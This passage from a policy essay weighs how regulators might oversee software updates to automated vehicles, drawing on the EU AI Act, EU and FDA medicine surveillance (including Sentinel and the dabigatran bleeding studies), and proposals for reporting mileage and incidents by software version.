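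The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These duties mostly do not apply to vehicles. The Act leaves cars to the EU's type-approval laws and requires only that the Commission take certain AI requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15, so its provision on feedback loops may eventually apply to cars through vehicle law. The Act's duties on planned changes, monitoring and incidents (Articles 43, 72 and 73) are not among them and will not apply to cars directly.

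### What medicine regulators can demand

Medicine regulators can ask for much more after approval. In the EU, a company applying to sell a new medicine submits a risk management plan. The plan lists known risks, possible risks and gaps in the evidence, such as a lack of data on pregnant women, and explains how the company will study or reduce each. The company then usually sends periodic safety reports, by default every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two and every three years after that. In each report, the company weighs the new evidence against the medicine's benefits.

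EU rules on changes to a medicine depend on the risk. A company can make a minor administrative change and report it later. For some other small changes, it must notify the authority and wait, normally for 30 days. Major changes need approval first. If new evidence reveals an urgent danger, the company can restrict the medicine's use almost immediately, unless the authority objects within 24 hours. Vehicle regulators could distinguish between changes in the same way, so that rules meant to stop dangerous updates don't also delay urgent repairs.

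Regulators can also require studies. In the United States, the FDA may order a company to study a serious risk after approval, but only if it finds that reports and its own surveillance of health records will not be enough. It may require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough.

That surveillance system is called Sentinel. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to gain access to records on 100 million patients by 2012. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, rather than pooling them in one database. To answer a question, the FDA sends a program to its partners, who run it on their own data and return mostly summary results. Unlike voluntary reports, these records let the FDA count both the patients who took a drug and those who were harmed.

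The anticoagulant dabigatran shows the benefits and limits of direct access to data. After approving the drug in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, though publicity about the new drug had probably brought in extra reports. A pilot version of Sentinel let the agency quickly compare bleeding rates by days of use. Among new users, it found 1.6 hospital cases of stomach or intestinal bleeding per 100,000 days on dabigatran, compared with 3.5 on the older drug warfarin. But this comparison did not adjust fully for differences between the patients. A later, more careful FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients found 28% more major stomach or intestinal bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, along with fewer strokes and deaths.

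### Should regulators have direct access to fleet data?

The International Transport Forum recommends that authorities require reports of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distance driven, the driving environment and the system's capabilities. It adds that reports of near misses may also be useful. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives", according to Holland & Knight (2026), though the proposal as quoted does not specify which data.

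Carmakers object to the reporting burden. In comments on the draft global regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported the text overall but warned that the required reports could duplicate ones that US companies already file. It also said the definition of a reportable injury was too broad, because "medical attention" might include going to a pharmacy for a bandage. This is a reasonable criticism of badly chosen thresholds, but a weaker argument against collecting mileage, which the Standing General Order does not cover.

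Reporting mileage by software version would take fairly little work. If all 106 companies named in the order spent two hours a month on it, that would add about 2,500 hours a year, or 13%, to the 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates for the current order. The first report would take longer, and companies with poor records would have to improve them. NHTSA already asks for monthly mileage when it investigates a company, so some companies would just be doing part of this work earlier.

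Privacy and trade secrets are more serious concerns for detailed data. A car's location history can reveal where its owner lives and worships, camera footage shows people who never agreed to take part, and sensor logs could reveal trade secrets. Monthly totals by version, city and road type carry much less risk, though in a small town with three equipped cars even a total may reveal something about their owners.

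Regulators could borrow Sentinel's method for the rest. NHTSA might ask every developer to count, for each software version, how many lane closures its cars passed and how often they entered the closed lane. Developers would run the query on their own logs and return only the counts, keeping the video. However, a car developer would be checking its own product, whereas Sentinel's partners are mostly insurers and hospitals, which did not make the drug under study. The regulator would therefore need the right to inspect a random sample of the recordings and to compare the counts with police reports and complaints.

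Requiring approval before release can delay a repair, while access to data does not by itself. Suppose a fix would prevent one injury crash every two weeks. A four-week review would then allow two injury crashes that the fix would have prevented. Suppose also that one update in twenty doubles the fleet's injury crash rate, that monitoring would stop such an update after about 13 extra injury crashes, and that review would catch half of these updates. Review would then prevent about 0.3 injury crashes per update on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 13), so waiting for this fix does more harm than good.

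The case for prior approval is stronger if the update adds a new ability instead of fixing a danger, because delaying it then does little harm to safety. It is also stronger if the likely failure would kill someone rather than cause a minor injury, or if monitoring is too poor to catch the problem early. Prior approval therefore makes the most sense for a major expansion, such as driving on freeways for the first time. For routine retraining, it is better for regulators to require immediate notice of each version and regular reports of its miles and incidents, and to allow urgent fixes at once and review them afterwards.

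Regulators would need staff who can analyse the data, and the International Transport Forum warns that these skills are concentrated in private companies. An authority would learn more from checking a monthly table of miles and crashes by version than from receiving every log with no one to analyse them.
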